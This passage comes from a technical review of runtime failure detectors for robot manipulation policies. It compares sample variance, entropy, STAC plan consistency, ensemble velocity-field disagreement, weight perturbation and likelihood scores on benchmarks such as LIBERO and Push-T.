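| Total variance | 75.2 ± 5.1 | 67.9 ± 16.0 | 74.5 ± 12.2 |
| Gripper variance | 75.2 ± 5.1 | 69.3 ± 14.8 | 74.4 ± 12.1 |
| Rotation variance | 61.1 ± 10.6 | 62.1 ± 9.4 | 77.3 ± 8.7 |
| Translation variance | 54.7 ± 7.6 | 55.9 ± 19.2 | 80.0 ± 9.1 |
| Cluster entropy | 72.1 ± 1.0 | 73.7 ± 16.0 | 80.5 ± 8.7 |

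For π0 on LIBERO, total variance and gripper variance differ by only 0.01 points on both the seen and the unseen tasks. The most likely explanation is scale. *SAFE* defines total variance as the trace of the covariance, without rescaling, so a large gripper term can dominate the total.

This did no harm for π0, because most of the signal happened to be in the gripper actions. Translation variance was barely better than guessing on unseen tasks and scored 49.4 on seen ones. The gripper may be more informative because, after a missed grasp, the policy's sampled actions are split between closing the gripper again and moving on, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

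For π0-FAST the order reverses, and translation alone beats the total by 5.5 points. That policy mostly failed on LIBERO because unstable actions sent the arm into odd positions, which fits with translation being the better signal. Both orderings are tentative. π0 succeeded in 85% of its LIBERO rollouts, so each run had only around 20 failures among its 150 rollouts on unseen tasks.

Rescaling would therefore change the total score without necessarily improving it. For π0, it would give more weight to two components with little signal. In theory, rescaling doesn't change the ranking by differential entropy, because multiplying one dimension by a constant adds the same amount to every score. But with a grid or a clustering limit, the choice of scale does matter. It makes sense to compute each component separately and check which ones are associated with failure for the given policy.

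The π0 result also casts some doubt on leaving out the gripper, which was the most useful component there. Römer and colleagues use only end-effector positions, and Agia and colleagues drop on-off gripper commands from STAC because discrete values can make the comparison less reliable. Both groups worked with smaller policies trained for one task, so their choices may have been right for those policies.

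Entropy didn't clearly outperform variance in these results either. Cluster entropy was about six points better in two of the three settings and three points worse on π0 with LIBERO, and most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Römer and colleagues illustrate the advantage of entropy with a diagram, but they didn't test their method against variance. The two-route example shows that variance can fail badly, but how often it does so in practice is less certain.

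### Variance on Push-T and box closing

Agia and colleagues tested variance directly by summing it over each rollout and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the sums from successful rollouts in familiar conditions. This method performed poorly on Push-T, which they attribute to high variance in both successful and failed rollouts. The task resembles the two-route example because the robot can push the block from several sides.

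On box closing, variance detected only 26% of failures and raised false alarms in 4% of successes. Its overall accuracy was 72%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 67%, the policy's success rate in these rollouts. In tests with unfamiliar box sizes, alarms came after 17.3 seconds on average, in a task with a 24-second limit.

The existence of several valid routes is a less convincing explanation for the missed failures in the box-closing task. A scripted controller generated the demonstrations, choosing waypoints to suit each starting position, and Agia and colleagues rate the task as less multimodal than Push-T. The low detection rate means that in most failures the samples were not much more spread out than in a normal success. STAC caught nearly all of the same failures, so the samples within each call may have agreed fairly well while the plan changed from one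 call to the next. Variance is computed separately for each call, so it misses such changes.

Variance did better when a real robot pushed a chair under a table. It caught six of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. With only ten failures, one detection more or less would change the detection rate by ten percentage points.

### The cost of extra samples

A graphics card can process ten chunks in parallel, so drawing them takes less than ten times as long as drawing one. *SAFE* reports that drawing ten samples on an Nvidia RTX 3090 made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. The researchers considered this too slow for controlling a real robot and left the sampling-based scores out of their real-robot tests.

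The delay may be acceptable on some robots. Suppose a call takes 100 milliseconds for one sample and 152 for ten. A robot that executes eight actions at 20 per second moves for 400 milliseconds before it needs the next chunk, and it can do the extra computing during that time. A robot that stops to wait for each chunk would wait an extra 52 milliseconds per call.

Drawing many more samples is practical with small policies. Agia and colleagues used 256 per call for the chair, and Römer and colleagues used 30 for the rope. For a large VLA, ten may be near the practical limit. In about a third of calls, ten samples would include no example of a route the policy takes 10% of the time.

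## Comparing each plan with the one before

A good policy can keep both routes around the obstacle open for a while, but it shouldn't set off to the left, then turn right, then left again. A policy that switches like this may have little spread in its sampled actions at each step, so spread can rank it as safer than a policy that keeps both routes open. Comparing each plan with the one before can rank the two correctly.

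STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), the part of Sentinel that checks for erratic failures, compares each plan with the one before. Agia and colleagues reason that the later actions in a chunk only make sense if the scene develops as it did in training. It usually does in familiar conditions, so the next chunk continues the plan. In unfamiliar conditions, the robot may end up somewhere the plan didn't allow for, and the next chunk can be quite different.

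### How STAC works

When a robot executes h = 8 actions from each chunk of H = 16, actions 9 to 16 of one chunk cover the same moments as actions 1 to 8 of the next. In general, the overlap is H − h actions long. STAC uses it as follows:

1. Draw a batch of chunks, execute the first h actions of one of them, and store the remaining H − h actions of every chunk.
2. At the next call, draw a new batch from the new observation and take the first H − h actions of each chunk.
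3. Measure the distance between the two batches.
4. Add this distance to a running total, and sound the alarm when the total passes a threshold.

STAC uses each batch in two comparisons, so it needs no more samples than measuring variance does. Because it keeps a running total of the distances, slight but constant jitter can set off the alarm even if no single distance is unusually large.

Two individual chunks can take different routes by chance, so the third step compares whole distributions. One way to do this is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a and a′ from the old batch and b and b′ from the new one, its square is

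$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

The similarity function k is 1 for identical chunks and falls toward 0 as the distance between chunks grows, at a rate that depends on the kernel width β. If both batches come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel, however wide that distribution is.

The alternative is KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities:

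$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\Vert\,\text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\text{new}}\left[\ln\frac{p_\text{new}(b)}{p_\text{old}(b)}\right]$$

This version averages over the new samples and is large when they include actions that were very unlikely under the old plan. Swapping the two batches gives a different number, which is large when the new plan has dropped actions the old one included. A diffusion policy doesn't provide these densities directly, so Agia and colleagues estimate them by placing a smooth bump on every sample.

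### Undecided, committed or reversed

This example uses the same two routes as before, at −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each and β = 1. The table gives the exact distances for four pairs of consecutive plans.

| Old plan | New plan | Variance of new plan | MMD² | KL over new samples | KL over old samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Left or right | 1.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
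| Left or right | Left | 0.0025 | 0.49 | 0.69 | About 400 |
| Left | Left or right | 1.0025 | 0.49 | About 400 | 0.69 |
| Left | Right | 0.0025 | 1.95 | 800 | 800 |

The advantage of these distances over spread is that they single out a policy that has just reversed. Such a policy gets the highest scores, although its variance is 400 times smaller than that of a policy that stays undecided, which scores 0 on every distance.

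In the second row, a policy with two open routes settles on the left one. Nothing has gone wrong, but MMD² rises from 0 to 0.49, a quarter of the score for a full reversal. These increases add up over a long task, so four such choices total 1.95, the same as one reversal.

In theory, KL over the new samples handles this best. It gives a low score to a plan that only drops options and a very high score to one that brings back an option the policy had ruled out. But wide kernels in the density estimate shrink this difference, and the advantage didn't appear in tests. On Push-T, Agia and colleagues found that MMD and KL performed about equally well. On box closing, KL over the new samples raised false alarms in 11% of successful runs, compared with 4% for KL over the old samples and 6% for MMD.

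### Results with the original method

Of the detectors that Agia and colleagues compared on Push-T, where variance did poorly, only STAC exceeded 90% balanced accuracy.

STAC also had the highest accuracy on box closing, at 96%. With unfamiliar box sizes, it raised alarms an average of 14.7 seconds into the 24 seconds allowed. Comparing plans may not have been essential there, since a score based on the policy's own denoising error reached 94%. That score fell below 90% balanced accuracy on Push-T, so the case for comparing plans is stronger when there are many valid routes.

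On the real chair-pushing task, STAC caught eight of ten failures and variance caught six, with one false alarm each. This difference is weak evidence that STAC is better, and STAC's result also depended on chunk length. With chunks of 8 actions instead of 16, it caught all ten failures but raised two false alarms.

### The commitment objection

Römer and colleagues argue that STAC tends to indicate high uncertainty when a policy settles on a route. The plans just before and just after that moment can differ a lot because the policy produced them from different observations. This is the case in the second row of the table, so the objection is mathematically correct.

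They tested STAC with MMD against their action-chunk entropy on five tasks. In Sorting, an arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. In Stacking, it has to choose one of several blocks and place it in a target area. The Push-T and chair rollouts came from the original STAC study.

| Task | Failures STAC caught | STAC's false alarms | STAC, balanced accuracy | Entropy, balanced accuracy |
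|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 9% | 14% | 48% | 65% |
| Stacking | 35% | 4% | 66% | 73% |
| Push-T | 49% | 7% | 71% | 71% |
| Rope pretzel | 69% | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| Chair | 100% | 25% | 88% | 80% |

STAC raised few false alarms on Sorting, Stacking and Push-T, the tasks with the most valid routes, which suggests that harmless commitments were not setting off the alarm. Its main problem was missed failures. Commitments could still have contributed to these indirectly, because the threshold comes from successful rollouts, which contain the same jumps, and so may be too high for a real reversal to reach.

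There is a simpler explanation for some of the misses, though. The robot often fails at Stacking because it can't grasp a block, and it can fail to grasp quite consistently. Sentinel leaves consistent failures to its vision-language monitor, which Römer and colleagues excluded because they considered such monitors too slow for early prediction. They didn't count how often a commitment caused a jump, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

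STAC caught only 49% of failures on Push-T here, whereas Agia and colleagues report 95% on the same task. One major difference is that Römer and colleagues added up only the last 15 distances, in rollouts of up to 38 policy calls, to reduce the effect of rollout length. If they are right about that effect, rollout length accounts for much of STAC's original success on Push-T. But a total over the whole rollout also picks up mild inconsistency that persists throughout, which is why it was used. Comparing successes and failures at the same elapsed time would help separate the two effects.

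STAC beat entropy on the chair rollouts, which is consistent with either interpretation. Those rollouts lasted eight policy calls on average, so a window of 15 covered most of them completely and STAC ran almost as designed.

Agia and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in the original paper. They note that sampled actions can differ when a policy commits to a route, and give this as a reason to compare distributions instead of single chunks. As the table of distances shows, comparing distributions removes the jumps in distance that occur while a policy is undecided, but not the jump when it commits. Agia's 2026 dissertation presents the same results and doesn't list commitment among the limitations.

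### Using one sample per call

Large VLAs are slow to sample, so *SAFE* also tested STAC-Single, which compares just one chunk from each call with one from the previous call. The table gives the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, multiplied by 100, with total variance for comparison.

| Score | π0, LIBERO | π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | π0-FAST, LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, 10 samples | 47.9 | 62.2 | 85.3 |
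| STAC-Single | 69.4 | 70.4 | 81.2 |
| Total variance | 75.2 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

It seems odd that throwing away nine of the ten samples could help. A likely reason is that the single-sample score also measures spread. For two independent draws from plans with means μ_old and μ_new and total variances V_old and V_new, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_\text{old}-\mu_\text{new}\rVert^2 + V_\text{old} + V_\text{new}$$

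MMD cancels the contribution of spread, which makes sense if the spread is harmless. But for π0 on LIBERO, variance was a useful sign of failure, so cancelling it removed information. With π0-FAST, where variance was a weaker signal than consistency, the ten-sample version did better than STAC-Single on unseen tasks but slightly worse on seen tasks, so that reversal is tentative.

Ten samples may also be too few for MMD. If the averages in the formula include each sample paired with itself, an undecided policy in the two-route example scores about 0.1 by chance alone each time two plans are compared. After 20 comparisons, these scores add up to as much as a full reversal. With 256 samples, the error is about 0.004 per comparison.

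The kernel width could have made this worse. *SAFE* set it to 1 for every policy, while Agia and colleagues adapted it on Push-T to the typical distance between samples. If nearly all pairs of chunks are much farther apart than the kernel width, k is close to 0 for those pairs and the score hardly changes, whatever the robot does.

A single sample has another advantage, because it is normally the chunk that the robot executes. Suppose both routes are open and the robot starts to the left. If the next chunk also goes left, the distance is small, and the unused right-hand route doesn't affect it. If the next chunk goes right, the distance is large because the robot has changed course.

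Even so, the executed chunk is not a reliable reference. Agia and colleagues measured the distance from its remaining actions to the closest chunk in the new batch. In the two-route example, this distance would be small if the policy committed to the route it had started and large if it reversed. But on box closing, the method raised false alarms in 73% of successes with unfamiliar boxes, and it also did worse than STAC on Push-T. They attribute its false alarms on Push-T to the randomness of individual draws. A consistency error can still be useful as one of several inputs, and ActProbe feeds one to a trained detector.

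### When there is no overlap

If the robot executes its whole chunk before planning again, h equals H, the overlap is empty, and neither version of STAC can produce a score. Neither version can score OpenVLA either, because this older VLA outputs only one action per call, which is why *SAFE* reports no consistency results for it.

A short overlap can be enough. On box closing, STAC's accuracy was 93% with an overlap of four actions and 98% with twelve. More overlap isn't always better, however, if it comes from planning more often. On Push-T with 16-action chunks, Agia and colleagues varied how many actions the robot executed before the next call:

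| Actions executed | Actions in the overlap | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 61% |
| 4 | 12 | 78% |
| 8 | 8 | 95% |

They attribute the drop to the short time between plans. After two actions the scene has barely changed, so consecutive plans look alike even when the rollout is going wrong.

If a robot normally executes every action in a chunk, executing fewer would make consecutive plans overlap, but it would also change how the robot moves. A monitor could instead call the policy halfway through each chunk, compare the new plan with the remaining actions, and then discard the new plan. This would leave the robot's motion unchanged but double the number of policy calls.

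## Measuring disagreement between trained copies of the policy

When a policy's samples split between going left and right around an obstacle, the split alone doesn't show whether the demonstrators went both ways or the obstacle is unfamiliar. A second copy of the policy, trained on the same demonstrations but with different randomness, can help distinguish these cases. Both copies should have learned the same split if the demonstrators went both ways, but they may extrapolate differently if the obstacle is unfamiliar, because the demonstrations don't determine what to do there. Researchers call a set of such copies an ensemble.

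### Splitting the entropy

Let A be an action chunk, o the observation, D the training data and θ the weights of one copy. Averaging the action distributions of all plausible copies gives a combined distribution, whose entropy has two parts:

$$H[p(A\mid o,D)] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p(A\mid o,\theta)]\big] + I(A;\theta\mid o,D)$$

The first part is the entropy of each copy's action distribution, averaged over the copies, and is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the mutual information between the action and the weights, and is the epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we can learn from a sampled chunk about which copy produced it, so it is zero when all copies have the same distribution, even if that distribution is wide.

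Take two copies and the usual routes at −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. The entropies are in nats.

| What the two copies do | Total entropy | Average entropy of one copy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split between left and right | −0.88 | −0.88 | 0 |
| One always goes left, the other right | −0.88 | −1.58 | 0.69 |
| Both drive straight at the obstacle | −1.58 | −1.58 | 0 |

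The pooled samples look the same in the first two cases, and only the mutual information distinguishes them. The mutual information is also zero in the third case, where both copies are wrong in the same way.

### From entropy to velocity fields

A flow policy doesn't readily provide the probability densities needed to compute mutual information. In June 2026, Römer and colleagues proposed velocity-field disagreement, which starts from an approximate upper bound. With M copies, the bound is the average KL divergence over all pairs:

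$$I(A;\theta\mid o,D) \lesssim \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,p_j)$$

This bound can be very loose. The KL divergence between the copy that goes left and the copy that goes right is 800 in each direction, so the average over all four pairs is 400 (each copy paired with itself adds zero). The mutual information is only 0.69, the most that two equally weighted copies can reach. Because the bound is loose but keeps growing as the copies move further apart, it is better for ranking observations than for measuring information.

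Computing the KL divergence directly would still be too expensive for a long action chunk. Römer and colleagues proved that the velocity fields are enough:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_1\,\Vert\,p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{1,s}}\lVert v_1(x,s)-v_2(x,s)\rVert^2\,ds$$

Here p_{1,s} is the distribution of the first copy's partly denoised samples at time s. The proof has three steps:

1. Both copies start from the same Gaussian noise, so their KL divergence is 0 at s = 0. The final value is the sum of all the changes between s = 0 and s = 1.
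2. A velocity field determines how its probability density moves. From this, the rate of change at time s works out as the average, over the first copy's samples, of (v_1 − v_2) · (∇log p_{1,s} − ∇log p_{2,s}).
3. For the straight lines used in flow matching, ∇log p_s(x) = (s·v(x,s) − x)/(1 − s). Subtracting one copy's expression from the other's cancels x and leaves (v_1 − v_2)·s/(1 − s). Putting this into the second step gives the squared difference and its weight.

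Two one-dimensional policies provide a check. If their actions follow N(0,1) and N(m,1), their velocities differ by m(1−s)/(s²+(1−s)²) at every x. The formula then gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{m^2\,s(1-s)}{\left(s^2+(1-s)^2\right)^2}\,ds = \frac{m^2}{2}$$

which is the standard KL divergence between these two distributions.

In practice, the method follows one copy's denoising path and evaluates the other copy's velocity at the same points. With N Euler steps at times s_ℓ = ℓ/N, the score is

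$$u(o) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\big\lVert v_i(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell},s_\ell)-v_j(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell},s_\ell)\big\rVert^2$$

where x^{(i)} is the path that copy i follows from the noise x_0. The weight is 0 for pure noise and, with ten steps, reaches 9 at the last one.

Ten steps are enough for the two wide Gaussians, where the estimate is 0.498m² instead of 0.5m². For the narrow left and right copies, ten steps give an estimate of about 300 instead of 800, and 82% of that estimate comes from the last step. Scores calculated with different numbers of steps are therefore not comparable.

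### Why comparing finished actions is weaker

A simpler method is to sample finished action chunks from each copy and measure how far apart they are. Römer and colleagues tested one version, Action-L2, which is the average distance between chunks from different copies, with each chunk generated from its own noise sample.

Suppose both copies have learned both routes perfectly. Half of the pairs contain one left and one right chunk, so Action-L2 is about 1, even though the copies are identical. If each copy instead has a single narrow target and the two targets are 0.2 apart, Action-L2 is about 0.2. Action-L2 therefore wrongly scores the identical copies as disagreeing more, whereas the KL divergence is 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) makes the same objection to ensembles, noting that the copies may disagree because a task has several viable strategies.

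Starting both copies from the same noise helps, because identical copies then produce identical chunks. But when a sample starts near the boundary between two routes, a tiny difference in the velocity fields can send one copy left and the other right. Velocity-field disagreement compares the copies at the same intermediate points, so it doesn't depend on where their paths end.

The disagreement score can still be high when nothing is wrong. If one copy has learned both routes and the other only the left one, the KL divergence from the first to the second is about 400. The uncertainty is epistemic, since more demonstrations could teach the second copy the missing route, but both copies are choosing valid actions.

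When several routes are valid, a worse problem arises if the robot executes the average of the copies' actions. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) trains several diffusion policies on the same data, uses the covariance of their predictions to detect unfamiliar input, and controls the robot with the mean of those predictions. If some policies steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, that mean could point straight at it.

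### Predicting which tasks will fail

Römer and colleagues first tested whether disagreement predicts how well a policy will do on each task. They fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained policy on the same demonstrations in different random orders. The demonstrations covered three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10, which they call LIBERO-Long, and 30 other LIBERO tasks. They then added five randomly chosen demonstrations from the ten LIBERO-Long tasks in each of 15 rounds. After each round, they compared each task's average disagreement score on its starting observations with its success rate.

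The table gives the rank correlation with the sign reversed, so 1 means that tasks with higher scores always had lower success rates. X-VLA has 0.9 billion parameters, and FastWAM is a world action model with 6 billion. GU (generative uncertainty) starts both copies from the same noise and adds up the log-variances of their finished actions.

| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
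| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| GU | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Action-L2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Action-chunk entropy, one copy | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

Consistent with the argument above, sharing the noise works better than drawing it separately, and comparing velocity fields works better still. However, the lead over GU on X-VLA is small given that the experiment had only three training runs. On FastWAM, action-chunk entropy tended to be higher on the tasks where the policy did better.

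In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) repeated the SmolVLA experiment and got 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement, but counting how many demonstrations the policy had seen of each task gave 0.82. Before the extra rounds, the policy almost always failed the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at the other three. A score could therefore do well in this test just by reflecting whether a task was in the training data.

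That ability is still useful because a robot in a new kitchen has no list of demonstrations to count, but it may not require a second copy of the policy. Keller and colleagues also used a single policy's internal representation to measure how well the training observations covered a new one, and this score reached 0.77.

Disagreement at the start of a rollout was much less useful for predicting which starting positions within a task would lead to failure. After ten rounds, its ROC-AUC was 0.55, barely above guessing. This was partly because of luck, as 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts at the same starting position. In a separate test with deliberate changes, such as a blacked-out wrist camera or a reworded instruction, the ROC-AUC was 0.75.

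Action-chunk entropy can also track missing data, at least at first. Keller and colleagues found that, before the extra rounds, the policy's samples spread more widely on the seven tasks without demonstrations, and the rank correlation between entropy and lack of data was 0.64. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, that correlation had fallen to 0.21, while the correlation for velocity-field disagreement was still 0.82. The spread of one network's samples may therefore appear to measure epistemic uncertainty only while the gaps in the data are very large.

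### Detecting failures during a rollout

Römer and colleagues tested a running alarm that scored every policy call in three settings. In Push-T, they ran a small policy trained on 50 demonstrations under familiar conditions. They also used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the LIBERO tasks, for example by moving the camera or dimming the lights. On a real arm, they added unfamiliar objects to the background. They set each alarm threshold using 10 or 20 successful rollouts per task.

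The comparison included two detectors that check only whether observations are unfamiliar. The first, logpZO, is a likelihood-based method. The second, random network distillation (RND), trains a small network to copy a fixed random network on familiar observations and treats a large copying error as a sign that an observation is unfamiliar. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm | Average |
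|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 64% | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| logpZO | 53% | 68% | 70% | 64% |
| RND | 50% | 67% | 69% | 62% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 55% | 75% | 54% | 61% |
| STAC | 55% | 70% | 43% | 56% |

Velocity-field disagreement's main advantage over the observation-based detectors was fewer false alarms. On average, it raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND. An unfamiliar piece of fruit in the background, for example, changes the observation but may not make the copies disagree about how to pick up a bowl.

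However, it caught fewer failures, 63% on average against 71% for RND. It caught only 30% when the real arm had to put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it, and 38% on Push-T. Its alarms on the real arm also came late, about halfway through the time allowed, while those from logpZO came after 14%. Its lead is therefore very small on timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for late alarms, at 0.60 against 0.59 for logpZO. An operator who needs time to step in may prefer logpZO's earlier alarms, even with more false ones.

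### The cost of extra copies

The acting policy computes its own denoising path during a rollout, so the monitor only has to run the other copies at points along that path. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to produce a chunk. Römer and colleagues measured how much time each version of the monitor added on the real-arm rollouts.

| Source of disagreement | Points compared per path | Paths per call | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
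|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained copies | 4 | 8 | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| Two trained copies | 4 | 8 | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| Two trained copies | 1 | 8 | 72% | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| Two trained copies | 1 | 1 | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| One copy and a version with perturbed weights | 1 | 1 | 68% | 29 ms | 1.17× |

Going from two copies of the policy to four raised accuracy by five percentage points but nearly tripled the added time. Comparing the copies at one point in the denoising process instead of four lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The later points, where the action chunk contains less noise, were the most informative.

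The timings don't account for the compute needed to train the copies or the space needed to store them. A second SmolVLA adds a manageable 550 million parameters, but a second ScaleVLA would add hundreds of billions.

### Perturbing the weights instead

The method in the last row of the cost table avoids training a second copy. Römer and colleagues added fixed Gaussian noise to the policy's weights, in proportion to how much each group of weights already varied. This scored 68%, far above action-chunk entropy on the same rollouts but slightly below logpZO and RND. Perturbing only the part that generates actions scored at most 62%, which suggests that the useful disagreement comes largely from how the model interprets the scene and the instruction.

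Lee and Har (2026) tested a similar idea on π0.5 in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They made four perturbed versions of the model by adding low-rank random matrices to weights in its vision-language part. A low-rank matrix is the product of two thin ones, so it takes little memory. All versions started from the same noise, and the score was the variance of their finished actions. Small perturbations probably keep most samples on the same route, so comparing finished actions is less risky here.

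The comparison method applied the same variance formula to five samples from one policy, so this design cleanly tests whether varying the weights works better than varying the noise. Across 6,000 rollouts on LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects and changes their appearance or surroundings, the average ROC-AUC was 0.866 for perturbing the weights and 0.814 for sampling. Perturbing the weights scored higher in all 12 test suites.

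The comparison with action-chunk entropy, which averaged 0.843, was less clear. Each method did better on six suites, and entropy did better on all three based on the long tasks of LIBERO-10. On a real arm that had to pick up an unfamiliar black cup, RND did best at 0.948, ahead of perturbed weights at 0.862. That test had one task and 20 failures, so unfamiliarity and failure may have been more closely correlated than usual.

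The method needs no training, but the strength of the perturbation is hard to choose without examples of failure. Lee and Har used 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real arm, where a strength of 0.3 gave an ROC-AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. They chose the real-arm value using ten failed rollouts.

### Dropout and Laplace approximations

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and leaving it on after training produces a different version of the policy on every run. Lee and Har point out that this doesn't suit a pretrained VLA that never used dropout in training, because switching parts off would disrupt it in ways it hasn't learned to handle.

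A Laplace approximation draws new weights from a Gaussian distribution around the trained ones, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss rises nearby. Römer and colleagues fitted one to the last layer of SmolVLA. Fitting took about five hours per model, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second copy for another round, and the resulting scores tracked task success much less closely.

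The training loss may be part of the problem. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fitting the approximation to a diffusion model's usual loss gives uninformative uncertainty about the policy's actions, and proposes a last-layer version that matches how the policy makes decisions. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) examines a weakness in BayesDiff, an earlier method that carries uncertainty along the denoising path but keeps only a separate variance for each coordinate. For an action chunk, this discards information such as whether all the later positions would shift left together.

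### When the copies share a mistake

If two copies of the policy both reach for the wrong mug, their disagreement won't reveal the failure. This could easily happen, because the copies usually share a pretrained model, an architecture and a set of demonstrations. If the requested mug was always on the left in the demonstrations, both copies may have learned to reach left and ignore the instruction.

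Keller and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensemble members often converged to similar functions. Römer and colleagues found that two copies predicted task success about as well as larger ensembles, and concluded that the copies had not collapsed into one solution. That evidence is ambiguous, since extra copies would also add little if they all made the same errors. The improvement from four copies on the real arm is better evidence that they differed in useful ways.

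In one test, Keller and colleagues changed the instruction in the middle of a rollout and checked whether velocity-field disagreement rose. When they heavily reworded the instruction but kept its meaning, disagreement detected the change with an ROC-AUC of 0.90. When they added "do not", which reverses the meaning, the ROC-AUC was only 0.63. The two copies seem to share a blind spot, probably because both treated the negated instruction much like the original.

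Perturbed versions of one policy should be even more prone to this, because they all start from the same trained weights. When Lee and Har moved the objects in one LIBERO-PRO suite, π0.5 failed 79% of the time, yet their score reached an ROC-AUC of only 0.64, its lowest result. But the score sometimes detects memorised behaviour. In another suite, the policy put a bowl where the plate used to be, and the score crossed its threshold before the mistake.

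Using separate pretrained models might remove some shared errors, but not those that come from the demonstrations. The two copies of the Push-T policy had no pretrained base but learned from the same 50 demonstrations, and velocity-field disagreement still missed 62% of their failures.

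## Estimating likelihood and reading the denoising path

Training and storing a second copy of a large policy takes a lot of compute and memory, and drawing many samples from one policy is slow. Several alarms avoid both problems by extracting more information from a single network. A flow policy's velocity field determines how probable each action is, how much a half-denoised chunk could still change, and whether the denoising path runs straight. Most of these signals measure spread in another form, so they raise many of the same false alarms when several different actions would work.

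### The likelihood of an action

The initial noise has a known probability density. As samples follow the velocity field, they crowd together in some places and thin out in others, and the density changes to match. Along a denoising path x(s), the rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log p_s(x(s)) = -\nabla\cdot v(x(s),s)$$

The divergence, ∇·v, is the sum of the derivatives of each velocity component with respect to its own coordinate. It is negative where neighbouring paths converge, which raises the density. Adding up the changes gives the exact log-likelihood of the finished chunk:

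$$\log p_1(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(x(s),s)\,ds$$

For example, compressing standard Gaussian noise into a mode with a standard deviation of 0.05 requires an integral of ln 0.05, or about −3.00.

The integral takes the most computation because the network outputs velocities but not their derivatives. For a chunk of 112 numbers, an exact divergence requires 112 derivative computations at every denoising step, each taking about as much computation as another run of the network. Hutchinson's estimator reduces this by drawing a random vector ε of +1s and −1s and computing εᵀJε, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of all the derivatives of v. The average over many draws approaches the divergence, but a few draws give a noisy estimate when the action dimensions depend on one another.

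Large denoising steps add a further error. With ten Euler steps, the integral for the narrow mode is −2.71 instead of −3.00. If all 112 dimensions had this error, the total would be off by 32 nats, far more than the 0.69 nats by which the log-likelihood changes when the samples split between two equally common routes.

Even an exact log-likelihood wouldn't show whether an action is safe. Of the three hypothetical policies described earlier, the third assigns a log-likelihood of 2.08 to driving into the centre of the obstacle. The first assigns only 1.38 to driving exactly along a valid route, because it divides its probability between two routes.

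Scoring a policy's action with the same policy's likelihood is also somewhat circular, since the policy mostly samples actions it considers likely. The average log-likelihood of its samples is the negative of the differential entropy. The negative log-likelihood of one action is therefore a noisy, one-sample estimate of entropy, and a robot choosing among eleven identical mugs would still look uncertain.

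### The likelihood of an observation

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the observation is instead of how likely the action is. The two likelihoods can easily differ. For example, an unfamiliar spatula beside a towel makes the observation unlikely without changing how the robot should fold the towel.

Their framework, FAIL-Detect, learns its scores from successful demonstrations only. One score, lopO, fits a flow model to observation embeddings (image features combined with the robot's state) and computes their exact log-likelihood. This runs into the same divergence integral, in 274 dimensions for one simulated task and 6,732 for one on a real robot. Their own score, logpZO, leaves the integral out:

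1. Train a flow model f that carries an observation embedding O to Gaussian noise Z along the line O + s(Z − O).
2. For a new observation, take one full step, Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
3. Use the squared length of Ẑ as the score.

The idea is that a familiar observation should end up looking like Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one should end up far from the origin, where such noise is rare.

That would make sense for a flow followed in many small steps, but not really for a single step. At s = 0, the network's input contains no trace of the noise Z that training paired with O. Since Z averages zero, the best prediction of Z − O is −O, and a perfectly trained network would send every familiar observation to exactly zero. So the score measures the network's prediction error, which probably grows on unfamiliar observations. On this reading, logpZO is closer to RND, which also relies on a network's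 errors, than to a likelihood.

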